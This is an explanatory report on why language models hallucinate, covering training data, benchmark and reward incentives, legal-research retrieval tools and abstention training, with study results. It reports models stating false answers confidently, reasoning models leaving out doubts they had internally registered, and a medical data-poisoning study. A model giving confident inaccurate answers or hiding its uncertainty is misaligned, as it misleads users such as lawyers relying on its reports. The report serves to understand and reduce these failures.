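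In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained with differential privacy replaced rare facts with false ones rather than leaving them out. Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can influence a model, so that the model does not reveal personal details. They fine-tuned a model on Wikipedia articles and asked it to write articles on AI topics. On average, 37.7% of claims were correct without privacy protection, 33.8% with moderate protection and 31.6% with stricter protection. The difference between the first two figures was not significant, but accuracy fell similarly in articles on science topics, and people who checked a sample of the articles on AI also found more unsupported claims with privacy protection.

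Privacy training spread the model's probability over more candidate words. Miao and Kearns had done roughly the opposite, concentrating probability on a few repeated facts. Together, the two studies suggest that moving a model away from its training text can reduce or increase hallucination, depending on where the probability goes.

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) found a benefit of singletons. They object to the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, because it would make scientific discovery by a language model practically impossible. In their version of the theory, some unseen statements are plausible candidates, and when a model proposes them, the ratio of discoveries to hallucinations depends on how plausible they are. If each candidate has an even chance of being true,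 the model should make one discovery for every hallucination.

Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects, then checked the proposals against results from after the models' original training. In both fields, training sets with more singletons led to more discoveries. The experiment measured discoveries, not hallucinations, so it does not test the bound directly. But it is a reason to hesitate before removing rare facts from training text, because doing so would lower the singleton rate but also leave the model with less to learn from. None of these three studies measured the singleton rate in the pretraining text of a leading commercial model, so the 20% figure for birthdays remains an illustration.

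### Other arguments that errors are unavoidable

Some researchers reach a broader conclusion with other arguments. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) uses a method the mathematician Georg Cantor invented to compare infinite sets. The paper lists all the models of a certain kind and defines the correct answers so that each model gets at least one question wrong, then extends the argument to every computable language model.

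*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version, in which there is a single set of correct answers that every model gets wrong on infinitely many questions. But as the title indicates, the error rate can still be tiny, because those questions may hardly ever come up. The theorem must also treat "I don't know" as unacceptable for infinitely many questions, because otherwise a program that always gave that answer would be a counterexample. The theorem therefore has little bearing on whether a legal research program has to invent cases.

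*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) replies that such reassurances assume that the training data adequately represent the world in which people use the model. In a changing world, no finite record of the past can guarantee correct answers about the future. This is true, but it applies equally to people, as the paper acknowledges. The argument rules out a guarantee of no errors but gives little indication of how many errors a model must make. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) addresses that question by constructing formal languages for which no method can reduce the hallucination rate below a chosen level, however narrow the range of its output. It does not show that legal English resembles any of these languages.

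The most serious rival explanation is limited memory. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) assume perfect data in which every fact has appeared, and they let the model reject whatever it has not learned, so neither missing facts nor a lack of abstention can explain an error. They prove that if the model has too little room to store every arbitrary fact exactly, the most efficient strategy is to recognise all the facts and also accept some falsehoods with the same confidence.

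Under Guo and Li's theorem, a store that always recognises real facts needs about 3.3 more bits of memory per fact for each tenfold reduction in the share of falsehoods it accepts. Suppose there are a million plausible fake citations for every real one. A store that wrongly accepts one fake in a thousand needs about 10 bits per real citation and still accepts 1,000 fakes for each real one. Reducing that to one fake per real citation takes about 20 bits. Guo and Li found the predicted pattern in small models trained on random strings and in larger models fine-tuned on invented identification numbers and real book ISBNs.

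This account fits invented citations better than the singleton result does, because it applies even to facts that appear many times. It is also consistent with Kalai and colleagues' suggestion that poor storage of titles may be responsible. However, it concerns judging statements rather than writing them, and Guo and Li do not estimate how much memory a commercial model uses for case law. Under their result, a model can also accept fewer falsehoods by rejecting more true facts, so it could avoid most false citations but would often fail to confirm real ones.

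### "Insufficient data" and "statistical nature"

Fisher's explanation, "insufficient training data", is partly right. The singleton rate is a property of the data, and a model trained on many independent reports of a fact has less to guess. If a court says that a chatbot gave a false birthday because the training text contained too little about the person, the theory supports that as an explanation of why the knowledge was missing.

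The phrase wrongly suggests that enough data would solve the problem. Some facts never reach the public, and the cases a lawyer hopes for may not exist. Guo and Li also show that a model with limited memory can accept falsehoods even after complete training on perfect data. The model wrote a date at all because pretraining fitted it to text in which people who write about birthdays usually know them.

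The English guidance adds "the model's statistical nature", and the ICO and the EDPB taskforce refer to models' probabilistic nature. These phrases correctly describe how the errors begin, and they are more informative than a reference to bad data, because the theorems hold even for error-free text. But they do not show that a finished product must behave the same way. The proofs apply to a model that imitates its training text, and developers change that behaviour in post-training. A statistical model can abstain when its probabilities are spread thinly over many dates, instead of picking one.

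In the OpenAI article that Elrod cited in *Fletcher*, Kalai and colleagues call the claim that hallucinations are inevitable a misconception, because language models "can abstain when uncertain".

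## Why later training and testing can reward a confident guess

Models that can abstain often answer anyway, and researchers have blamed three things that come after pretraining. First, people who rate a model's answers may prefer confident ones. Reward models, which are programs that learn to predict those ratings, may also score confident answers higher. Second, reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards answers that score well on practice questions, usually gives a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". Third, developers compare models on leaderboards that count only right answers, which gives them a reason to prefer a model that guesses.

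People often treat these claims as one, but the problems they describe would need different fixes. Training the raters, as the attorneys general demanded, would not change a leaderboard, and a new leaderboard would change a model only if its developer cared about the score. Kalai and colleagues mainly blame the leaderboards, and most of the evidence on ratings and reinforcement learning comes from other researchers. Much of that evidence is experimental, whereas the case against leaderboards is based on an argument about incentives and a survey.

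### Why a guess beats an abstention

Accuracy-only grading gives one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know." If a model is 30% confident in its best guess at a birthday, guessing is worth 0.3 points on average. Guessing still scores higher than "I don't know" at lower confidence, since even a blind guess among 365 dates is worth about 0.003 points.

Kalai and colleagues prove the general result that abstaining is never a model's best response under this kind of grading, whatever probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. The proof is that at least one possible answer must have some chance of being right, and any chance of a point is better than a certain zero. The result also covers models with retrieval, because guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining when the search finds nothing useful.

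Whether a model should guess depends on the scoring. If a wrong answer loses one point, a guess with a 30% chance of being right is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, so the model should abstain. Under this rule, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% confident. Some large exams have deducted points for wrong answers, including the American SAT in earlier years and India's JEE.

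The argument is that guessing scores best, but taking a benchmark does not change the model. Scores affect the model only through people, who decide which training methods to keep and which version to release. Kalai and colleagues accept this in their article for OpenAI, writing that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but encourage guessing.

### What popular benchmarks give credit for

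Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks in mid-2025 to find out how common accuracy-only grading is. Eight came from two leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two were SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions. Nine of the ten give no credit for "I don't know".

The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. A reply that does not help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a "fair" reply with some faults, which may include hallucinations, gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a reply that contains a hallucination.

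Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and Kalai and colleagues chose them for their influence. HELM as a whole contains hundreds of tests, some of which accept "I don't know". One HELM question describes a Christian and a Muslim running from the scene of a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. Humanity's Last Exam also measures calibration, though its main score is accuracy. But developers do advertise their models' scores on the surveyed benchmarks. Google's published description of Gemini 2.5 Pro included results for SWE-bench, Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, a multiple-choice science test.

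The survey shows that accuracy-only grading was normal, but it does not measure how much this changed any model. Testing the effect of removing such grading would require changing the main leaderboards and then comparing the models that developers built afterwards, which is hard to do across a whole industry.

Kalai and colleagues also cite the SimpleQA comparison as evidence. The first three rows of the table are OpenAI's figures, and the other rows are derived from them.

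| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Right, as a share of questions attempted | 24% | 46% |
| Points per 100 questions, accuracy only | 24 | 22 |
| Points per 100 questions, with one point off per error | −51 | −4 |

The ranking depends on the size of the penalty. Deducting only a twentieth of a point per error would put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. With a full point deducted per error, a program that always printed "I don't know" would beat both models with a score of 0.

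The comparison is weak evidence about causes, because the two models differ in many ways besides how often they abstain. It also counts slightly against the strongest version of the leaderboard argument, because OpenAI released the newer model even though it scored lower on accuracy here.

### Reinforcement learning on right answers

In reinforcement learning, the same scoring rule determines how training changes the model. A common method draws a group of responses to one question, scores each one and makes the above-average ones more likely. Suppose a model gives ten responses to a hard question, of which three are right, five are wrong and two are abstentions. Right answers score 1 and the rest score 0, so the average is 0.3. The software makes the right answers more likely, and it makes the wrong answers and the abstentions less likely by the same amount as each other. If none of the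 ten is right, they all score 0 and the scores don't change the model.

Training can therefore make an abstention less likely but never more likely. It cannot directly make a wrong answer more likely either, but right and wrong answers are both definite, so a model rewarded for right answers may also learn the habit of giving definite ones. In *KARL* (2026), right-or-wrong rewards improved accuracy, even on kinds of question outside the training set, but they "entirely suppress abstention".

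Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the effect on four small open models. They trained the models on about 40,000 competition maths problems, then asked them questions that nobody could answer. In one, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one. The question asks for the erased number and gives the average of the rest, but not the starting number. A model with ordinary training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. Across three sets of such questions, the trained models declined to answer at most 16% of the time, and usually 2% or less.

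Song and colleagues then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the models for declining to answer them. Three of the four models declined 70% to 99% of the unanswerable questions, though the smallest model hardly changed on the unanswerable maths questions. Accuracy on solvable problems mostly fell by 5 percentage points or less, but it fell by up to 10 on one small set.

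This comes close to the removal test, since the models and the training method stayed the same, but Song and colleagues changed the questions as well as the reward. A problem with a missing number also differs from a question about a person's birthday, because somebody knows the birthday. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes an experiment that fits the birthday case better. Qwen3-8B, a language model, received a point for either a right answer or an admission of uncertainty, and nothing for a wrong answer.

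Before this training, Qwen3-8B rarely abstained on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and 22.3% of its answers were correct. Afterwards it abstained on 55.2% of the questions, and 40.2% of its answers were correct. As a share of all questions, correct answers fell from roughly 22% to 18%, while wrong answers fell from nearly 78% to 27%. The change is much like the difference between OpenAI's two models, but it happened within one model after a known change in the reward.

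### Models that reason before they answer

Reinforcement learning is a standard way to improve reasoning, so one might expect reasoning models to abstain less. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that called for abstention. In a typical question, the user requests a drug dose for a dog without giving its weight. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models from which developers had made them. They were worse at abstaining even in maths and science, where reasoning training helps most.

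The models had often detected the problem, since their written reasoning expressed doubt, but their final answers were definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models can internally detect whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. A lack of knowledge therefore poorly explains false answers to questions like these.

The 24% drop does not clearly show the effect of rewards, though, because both reasoning models learned by imitating reasoning that other models wrote, without reinforcement learning of their own. They may have copied the habit of always finishing with an answer. Kirichenko and colleagues also got mixed results when they varied how long OpenAI's o1 reasoned.

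*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reviews an experiment by Yin and colleagues, who gave models tasks for which no suitable software tool was available and counted how often they used a tool anyway. Reinforcement learning for reasoning made this more common, even when the training consisted of school maths problems without tools. The increase accompanied gains in reward, which supports the incentive explanation. But the same effect appeared when the researchers prompted a model to reason without any further training, so part of the problem may come from reasoning at length towards an answer, regardless of how the model had been rewarded.

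Reasoning also has benefits that tests of unanswerable questions don't measure. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, especially when it reasons, and Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning helps models recall stored facts. These findings are compatible with Kirichenko and colleagues' results, because reasoning helps a model find an answer that exists but may also make it less likely to say that there is none.

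### Raters who dislike hedging

In preference training, raters choose the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A bias in the raters can therefore pass to the reward model and then to the language model. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that raters preferred more assertive answers, and that assertiveness also distorted their judgement of whether an answer contained errors. Its evidence that training on such ratings makes models more assertive was preliminary.

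*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that this bias came from raters disliking hedging. They did not especially like words of certainty, which were slightly more common in the answers they rejected. A reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and statements with words of certainty 0.82. So the style that does best is a flat assertion with no comment on how sure the model is, which is how ChatGPT presented *Varghese*.

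Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, gave reward models pairs of answers that were identical except for the confidence stated at the end, which was 7 to 10 out of 10 in one and 0 to 3 in the other. The reward models consistently scored the more confident version higher, even when raters had rejected the answer. Ordinary training with such a reward model generally made language models more accurate but worse calibrated.

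Leng and colleagues then corrected a reward model so that it rewarded high confidence only for good answers. Language models trained with the corrected version stated their confidence more accurately than models trained on the same prompts with the original, and their answers were about as accurate overall. By the removal test, biased reward models are therefore a cause of overconfidence, at least in the two small models they trained.

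The bias has persisted through several generations of models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the top model in a standard ranking, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of some answers. All five scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When the right answer was hedged, their accuracy in choosing it fell by 22.6% on average. A fairly simple correction to the models' internal calculations reduced this bias significantly, but did little to reduce sycophancy, the fault that worried the attorneys general.

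These experiments explain why hallucinations sound confident better than they explain why a model answers when it doesn't know. If training removes "I think" from "I think it's 3 July", the answer is still a guess, but the reader loses the warning. Most of the experiments compare a blunt answer with a hedged one, and raters who dislike hedges may not prefer a false date to a plain "I don't know".

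Besides making GPT-4 less well calibrated, post-training may have made language models less likely to abstain from answering. In 2024 Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that early models had often avoided questions, while larger models with more post-training more often gave plausible wrong answers. The study could not easily separate the effects of size and post-training, since developers had usually increased both. Kirichenko and colleagues later compared Llama models of different sizes and found that size had almost no effect on abstention, which makes post-training the likelier explanation. All of these models are now old, and developers have since begun to train models to abstain.

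### Evidence from inside the models

In 2025 Anthropic found that its model Claude had an internal circuit that made it decline to answer by default. A familiar name could switch the circuit off. This is useful when the model has information about the person, but a model can recognise a name and still lack the fact that the user wants. It then guesses instead of declining.

Anthropic's finding may explain why a model would make up a passage in *El Al v. Tseng*, a real and well-known case, although ChatGPT in 2023 was a different model and may have worked differently. It explains *Varghese* less well, because the name of a nonexistent case should not be familiar unless parts of it are. The default of refusing probably comes from post-training, since a base model just continues text and is unlikely to refuse. If so, post-training had given Claude a defence against hallucination, and the false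 answers came from a fault in it.

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trace hallucination to pretraining instead. They collected 1,000 trivia questions that a model got right in all ten attempts and 1,000 that it got wrong in all ten. They then looked for neurons, the model's smallest computing units, whose activity distinguished the two groups, and found that fewer than one in a thousand were enough. In one model, Gemma-3-27B, they used these neurons to identify wrong answers to trivia questions with 83.6% accuracy, compared with 65.2% using the same number of random neurons.

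When Gao and colleagues made the neurons more active, models generally became more willing to accept false premises, give up a correct answer when a user objected, and follow harmful instructions. They interpret this as "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they ask for even when that means being less truthful. The same neurons also predicted errors in the base models, and post-training changed them less than other neurons in most models. Gao and colleagues conclude that the tendency arises in pretraining and that ordinary post-training largely preserves it.

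This agrees with Kalai and colleagues' theorem that errors begin in pretraining. It does not contradict their argument about why errors persist, because post-training that leaves a fault in place might have removed it under a different reward. Gao and colleagues also excluded abstentions from the wrong answers they used to find the neurons, so they were looking for neurons that distinguish right answers from wrong ones, not for whatever makes a model abstain.

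Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the work on two smaller models. They confirmed that a few neurons can predict hallucination, but of the 22 they selected in one model, 19 behaved very much like neurons outside the selection, and none of the 22 appeared in the results for all three sets of questions.

The effects of switching the neurons off were also small. Correct trivia answers fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, compared with 48.2% when random neurons in the same layers were switched off. Ideally, disabling a cause of hallucination would not reduce correct answers. But Cavus and colleagues graded refusals as wrong, so a model that had begun to abstain would also have scored lower. Their accuracy figures cannot distinguish refusals from wrong answers, a problem Kalai and colleagues also found in the leaderboards.

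### Does post-training do more good than harm?

One could object that post-training shouldn't be blamed for hallucination because it reduces hallucination on balance. Kalai and colleagues themselves cite evidence that preference training reduces some kinds of hallucination, including conspiracy theories. Post-training is also the stage where a model has to learn to abstain when it lacks a fact.

The best evidence on this comes from Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a version after each stage of post-training. Kirichenko and colleagues compared these versions with the base model. Training on sample answers and then on preferences made the models better at abstaining in most situations. The one exception was questions that left out necessary context, where abstention fell sharply as soon as the models were trained on sample answers, perhaps because few of the samples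 involved such questions. The last stage, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, made the models worse at abstaining.

The objection is therefore right about much of post-training. It also weakens the claim that raters are to blame, because preference training in Tülu 3 mostly increased abstention, whatever its effect on the models' tone. But a training stage can reduce hallucination overall and still leave more of it than necessary. To judge the incentives, we should compare post-training that rewards only right answers with post-training that also rewards abstention, rather than comparing post-training with none. In the Qwen3-8B experiment, changing the reward removed most of the wrong answers on PopQA, but also a few right ones.

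The evidence is less complete for the leading commercial models because their developers do not usually publish the rewards used in training or release a version after each stage. The experiments show that scoring can produce guessing, but it remains uncertain how much of the guessing in a particular version of ChatGPT came from scoring and how much was left over from pretraining.

### The sentence in *Noland*

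The explanation that Edmon took from *Forbes* comes closest to this account of any that courts have given. It describes models as "designed to maximize the chance of giving an answer", and therefore more likely to answer wrongly than to admit ignorance. Unlike "insufficient training data", it addresses why a model that doesn't know of a relevant case supplies one anyway. Even the word "admit" has some support, because reasoning models sometimes express doubts in their reasoning that they leave out of the answer.

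The sentence gets the aim of training slightly wrong. Accuracy-only rewards train a model to maximise its chance of a *right* answer. The model learns to always answer as a side effect, because it can never be right if it abstains. This matters if a court wants to know what the developer intended, because a developer who rewards right answers may not want wrong ones at all, and may not have noticed that the scoring treats a wrong answer the same as an abstention.

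On SimpleQA, o4-mini was more likely to answer wrongly than to abstain, but gpt-5-thinking-mini was not. Murray's original wording, which referred to "many" models, allows for such differences between models, but Fisher's description of hallucinations as "an inherent product" of generative AI does not. It would be more accurate to say that developers have often trained and tested these models in ways that reward guessing, and can change this.

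## What data cleaning, retrieval and abstention training achieve

A fair comparison of remedies needs the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. A program can avoid all wrong answers by refusing every question, and may well get the most right answers by always guessing, but neither approach is much use to a lawyer. Many studies report only one or two of these shares. Reporting is least complete for data cleaning, where experiments have mostly counted right answers.

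### Cleaner data and more data

Researchers can't test data cleaning by removing every falsehood from a model's training text, because nobody has a complete list of the falsehoods on the web. It is easier to add some and measure the damage, as Daniel Alber and colleagues did in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). They replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a large training text with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors, but did as well on standard medical tests as models trained on the original text. Cleaning can therefore prevent harm, but a developer who checked only standard test scores might not see the benefit.

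Removing true statements from the training data can also help. Gekhman and colleagues removed facts the model did not already know to limit the damage from fine-tuning. Those facts were correct, so a reviewer who checked the data for accuracy would have kept them.

Adding text has a measurable but slow effect. Kandpal and colleagues found that BLOOM-176B's accuracy rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in relevant documents. This figure comes from comparing different questions, so it is only a rough guide to how much extra documents would improve accuracy on a given question. Adding text is also impractical for routine district court decisions, which will not each have a thousand articles written about them.

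Rewording existing documents may be a cheaper option. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1* (2023), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on biographies of invented people, then tested them with questions about some of those people. With one biography per person, the models answered under 10% of the questions correctly. With several reworded and reordered versions of each biography, all containing the same facts, they answered over 95% correctly. This fits the evidence that models often store facts they cannot recall. The experiment used artificial text, so it gives no reason to expect gains of that size with case law.

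Cleaning the training data mainly reduces errors that a model learns from false text, and adding newer text corrects outdated law until the law changes again. Adding more text about real cases should also reduce the number of invented cases, except where no real case answers the question. Better training data does little to stop a model from misstating a document it has been given.

### Retrieval in legal research

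Retrieval should address more kinds of error, because the model does not have to recall the law. In 2024, Magesh and colleagues put about 200 questions to three commercial legal research products and to GPT-4 without retrieval. Some vendors were then advertising such products as free of hallucinations. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it, and as incomplete if it was a refusal or lacked proper support.

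| System | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | over 60% | 17% |
| GPT-4 without retrieval | 49% | 8% | 43% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate, but Lexis+ AI gave about three times as many accurate answers. Westlaw's product hallucinated less than GPT-4 but also gave fewer accurate answers, so some of the reduction in hallucinations came from answering less. The vendors have since changed these products, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

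In the most recent study, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, each combining one of two search methods with one of four language models. The test had 317 questions, on the GDPR in English and on Luxembourg's civil code in French. They split every answer into factual claims and counted the answers containing at least one claim that the evidence did not support. The share of such answers ranged from 8.3% for GPT-5 on the civil code to 48.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on the GDPR.

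The share of answers containing an unsupported claim depends heavily on their length. With the better search method, GPT-5 made about 18 claims per answer on the GDPR, and 1.5% of its claims lacked support. If those errors were independent, about 24% of the answers would contain at least one, and the actual figure was 20.1%. A lawyer who relies on a single sentence of such an answer faces a much smaller risk than one who copies the whole answer into a brief.

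The search method also mattered, though neither method was always better. On the GDPR questions, GPT-5 gave faulty answers 20.1% of the time with a search that matched words and 36.2% with one that compared meanings. On the civil code questions, Mixtral, an open model, gave faulty answers 41.1% of the time with the search by words and 13.7% with the search by meaning.

Das and colleagues repeated the test with six of the systems on 142 questions written by a legal expert. They conclude that the main trends held, and the small Llama model did badly again. But GPT-5 with word matching, which had the lowest rate on the civil code in the first test, gave faulty answers to 33.8% of the civil code questions in the second. GPT-4 with search by meaning had the lowest rate on both bodies of law, at 4.2% and 8.5%. Because the best system on the civil code changed between tests, a buyer could not safely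 choose a product from either test alone.

The study's stricter measure, which counts only claims that the evidence contradicts, also has a problem. For GPT-5 on the civil code, it gives a rate of 16.6% of answers, twice the 8.3% for contradicted and unsupported claims together. The narrower measure should not exceed the broader one, so the two must rest on different comparisons, and the lowest figures deserve some caution. The study shows that hallucination persists with retrieval, but it gives no abstention rates, so it doesn't show how many useful answers each system gave relative to its errors.

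### Why the right document is not enough

Retrieval adds passages to the prompt, but the model still generates text by predicting the next token. In the Ebola vaccine example, the source document made "2019" much more probable in the summary but did not rule out "2021", which may have fitted patterns from the training text.

The user's question also affects the probabilities. Das and colleagues asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, but a search for the relevant articles will find nothing that explicitly rules it out. A model that accepts the question's premise will describe the registry. On the expert's 26 GDPR questions with a false premise, GPT-5 with word-matching search gave a faulty answer 30.8% of the time, about twice its rate on general questions.

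Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, removed the search step by giving seven models the full text of a decision by New York's highest court and a one-line claim about it, like those lawyers put in brackets after a citation. The models had to decide whether the decision supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. A language model wrote the test's 3,396 claims, using examples from real briefs, and altered many of them, for instance by reversing the outcome or crediting the majority's view to a dissenting judge.

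The best models were correct up to 97% of the time. They found contradictions more easily than missing support, and did worst on claims that mentioned a plausible precedent the decision never cited. The difficulty is much like the one with the registry, because the model has to notice that something is absent.

A rate of 97% is high for one claim but less reassuring for a whole brief. If a program checked 30 citations and each check had an independent 3% chance of error, it would get all 30 right only about 40% of the time. It could still be a useful second check, particularly since some of the models' mistakes were rejections of good claims, which would only waste a lawyer's time.

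A model can quote a relevant source correctly and still give bad advice. *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives the example of someone who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline for an appeal is 30 days. One rule of appellate procedure sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases, but its next paragraph allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A wrong answer of "yes" that cites the first paragraph would pass a check that the source exists, is relevant and contains the words "30 days".

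Taranukhin and Shwartz argue that evaluators should check whether the cited authority supports the claim for this user's facts, court and date. Retrieving more text might help by supplying the next paragraph, but the model must also connect it to the user's situation. Retrieval therefore works well against invented cases, which a database lookup can expose, and less well against real cases that a model misreads.

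### How an error penalty enters the reward

Abstention training leaves the model's knowledge alone and changes what it does when that knowledge runs out. The simplest method gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and minus *L* points for a wrong answer. If the model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, a guess earns on average

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*).

Abstaining earns 0, so a guess is worthwhile only when this amount is positive. Rearranging gives the threshold

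*t* = *L*/(1 + *L*).

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and abstaining scores 0, the model should answer only when its confidence is above 3/4. A guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 − 3 × 0.7 = −1.8 points on average, so the model should abstain. At 80% confidence, a guess scores 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points on average, so the model should answer.

| Penalty *L* | Answer only above | Average score for a guess at 30% confidence |
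|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 |

In reinforcement learning, the penalty changes how each response scores relative to the others for the same question. In the earlier example of ten responses, three are right, five are wrong and two are abstentions. A penalty of 3 for each wrong answer lowers the average score from 0.3 to (3 − 15)/10 = −1.2. The abstentions, which score 0, are now above the average, so training makes them more likely, though it favours the right answers more.

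This only works if the model already abstains sometimes. If all ten responses are guesses, training has no abstention to reinforce, whatever the penalty. Developers may first have to supply sample answers in which the model declines to answer.

Kalai and colleagues propose that test instructions should state the penalty for a wrong answer, which determines how confident a model should be before it answers. The right penalty depends on the use. A game designer looking for storylines may want every guess, while someone who asks about a drug dose needs the model to answer only when it is highly confident. A model that adjusts correctly to the stated penalty could serve both, and a tester could check this by raising the penalty and seeing whether the model abstains more.

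### What the training studies found

*TruthRL* (2025), by Zhepei Wei and colleagues, uses this kind of reward with a penalty of 1. Compared with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards, it reduced hallucinations by 28.9% and raised a combined truthfulness score by 21.1% across four sets of factual questions. Models from different families improved both with and without retrieval, so abstention training can improve a system that already looks things up.

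A model can be trained to abstain without a penalty for wrong answers. In the experiment that rewarded Qwen3-8B equally for a right answer and an admission of uncertainty, the model lost one right answer for about every dozen wrong ones it avoided. But under that reward a model can never gain by answering, because an admission always earns the full point. With a penalty for wrong answers, it can gain by answering when its confidence is high.

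Another approach trains the model to report a probability with its answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Mehul Damani and colleagues gave each answer 1 point if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, then subtracted the squared difference between that score and the model's stated confidence. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, a model that states 30% scores 0.09 on average, while one that states 90% scores −0.27. The model therefore scores best when its stated confidence matches its chance of being right. The method made models much better calibrated without making them less accurate, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse.

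This training labels wrong answers with a low confidence score but does not remove them. A company can display the score, as the ICO suggested, or have its software withhold answers that score below a threshold. Of these methods, this training comes closest to directly repairing the damage that preference training does to calibration.

OpenAI has also trained a model to report its own failures. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Manas Joglekar and colleagues asked GPT-5-Thinking, after each answer, for a separate account of whether it had complied with its instructions. They rewarded this "confession" only for its honesty, and it did not affect the answer's score, so the model gained nothing by hiding a fault. In tests covering hallucination and several kinds of misconduct, the model often disclosed faults that its main answer had left out, and training modestly improved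 these disclosures.

A confession could alert a lawyer that a citation was a guess. But it comes after the false answer, so someone has to request it and read it. It also cannot reveal an error that the model is unable to detect.

### How often current models guess

Developers publish little about how they reward abstention in their commercial models, but anyone can measure how often a finished model guesses. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of 3,000 factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions the model guessed on instead of abstaining, out of those it failed to answer correctly.

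Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports late October rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

A rate of 59% means that the model gave a false answer to 59% of the questions it did not answer correctly, not to 59% of all questions. If it answered 60 questions in 100 correctly, it would get about 24 wrong and abstain on 16. A model with the same knowledge and Argon's rate would get about 2 wrong and abstain on 38.

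All these models predict tokens, so the popular explanation that hallucination comes from their statistical nature cannot account for the difference between 4% and 59%. Lack of knowledge, another popular explanation, does not account for it either, because GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy on the test.

The actual cause is much harder to identify. The models differ in training text, size, rewards and how long they reason, and they fail on different questions. If a model can answer a great many questions correctly, the rest may be mainly ones on which it has learned something plausible but false, and it would then be less likely to abstain.

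Comparisons within one company remove some of these differences. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had a rate 38 percentage points below that of Gemini 3 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Artificial Analysis lists almost the same accuracy for both models, 55% for the newer and 56% for the older. Per 100 questions, the newer model gave about 16 fewer wrong answers and 1 fewer right one. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly.

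Both companies evidently changed how their models behave when they lack an answer. Neither change isolates the effect of the reward, because a new model usually brings many changes at once. Both companies' rates also rose again later, OpenAI's from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's from Argon to Carbon.

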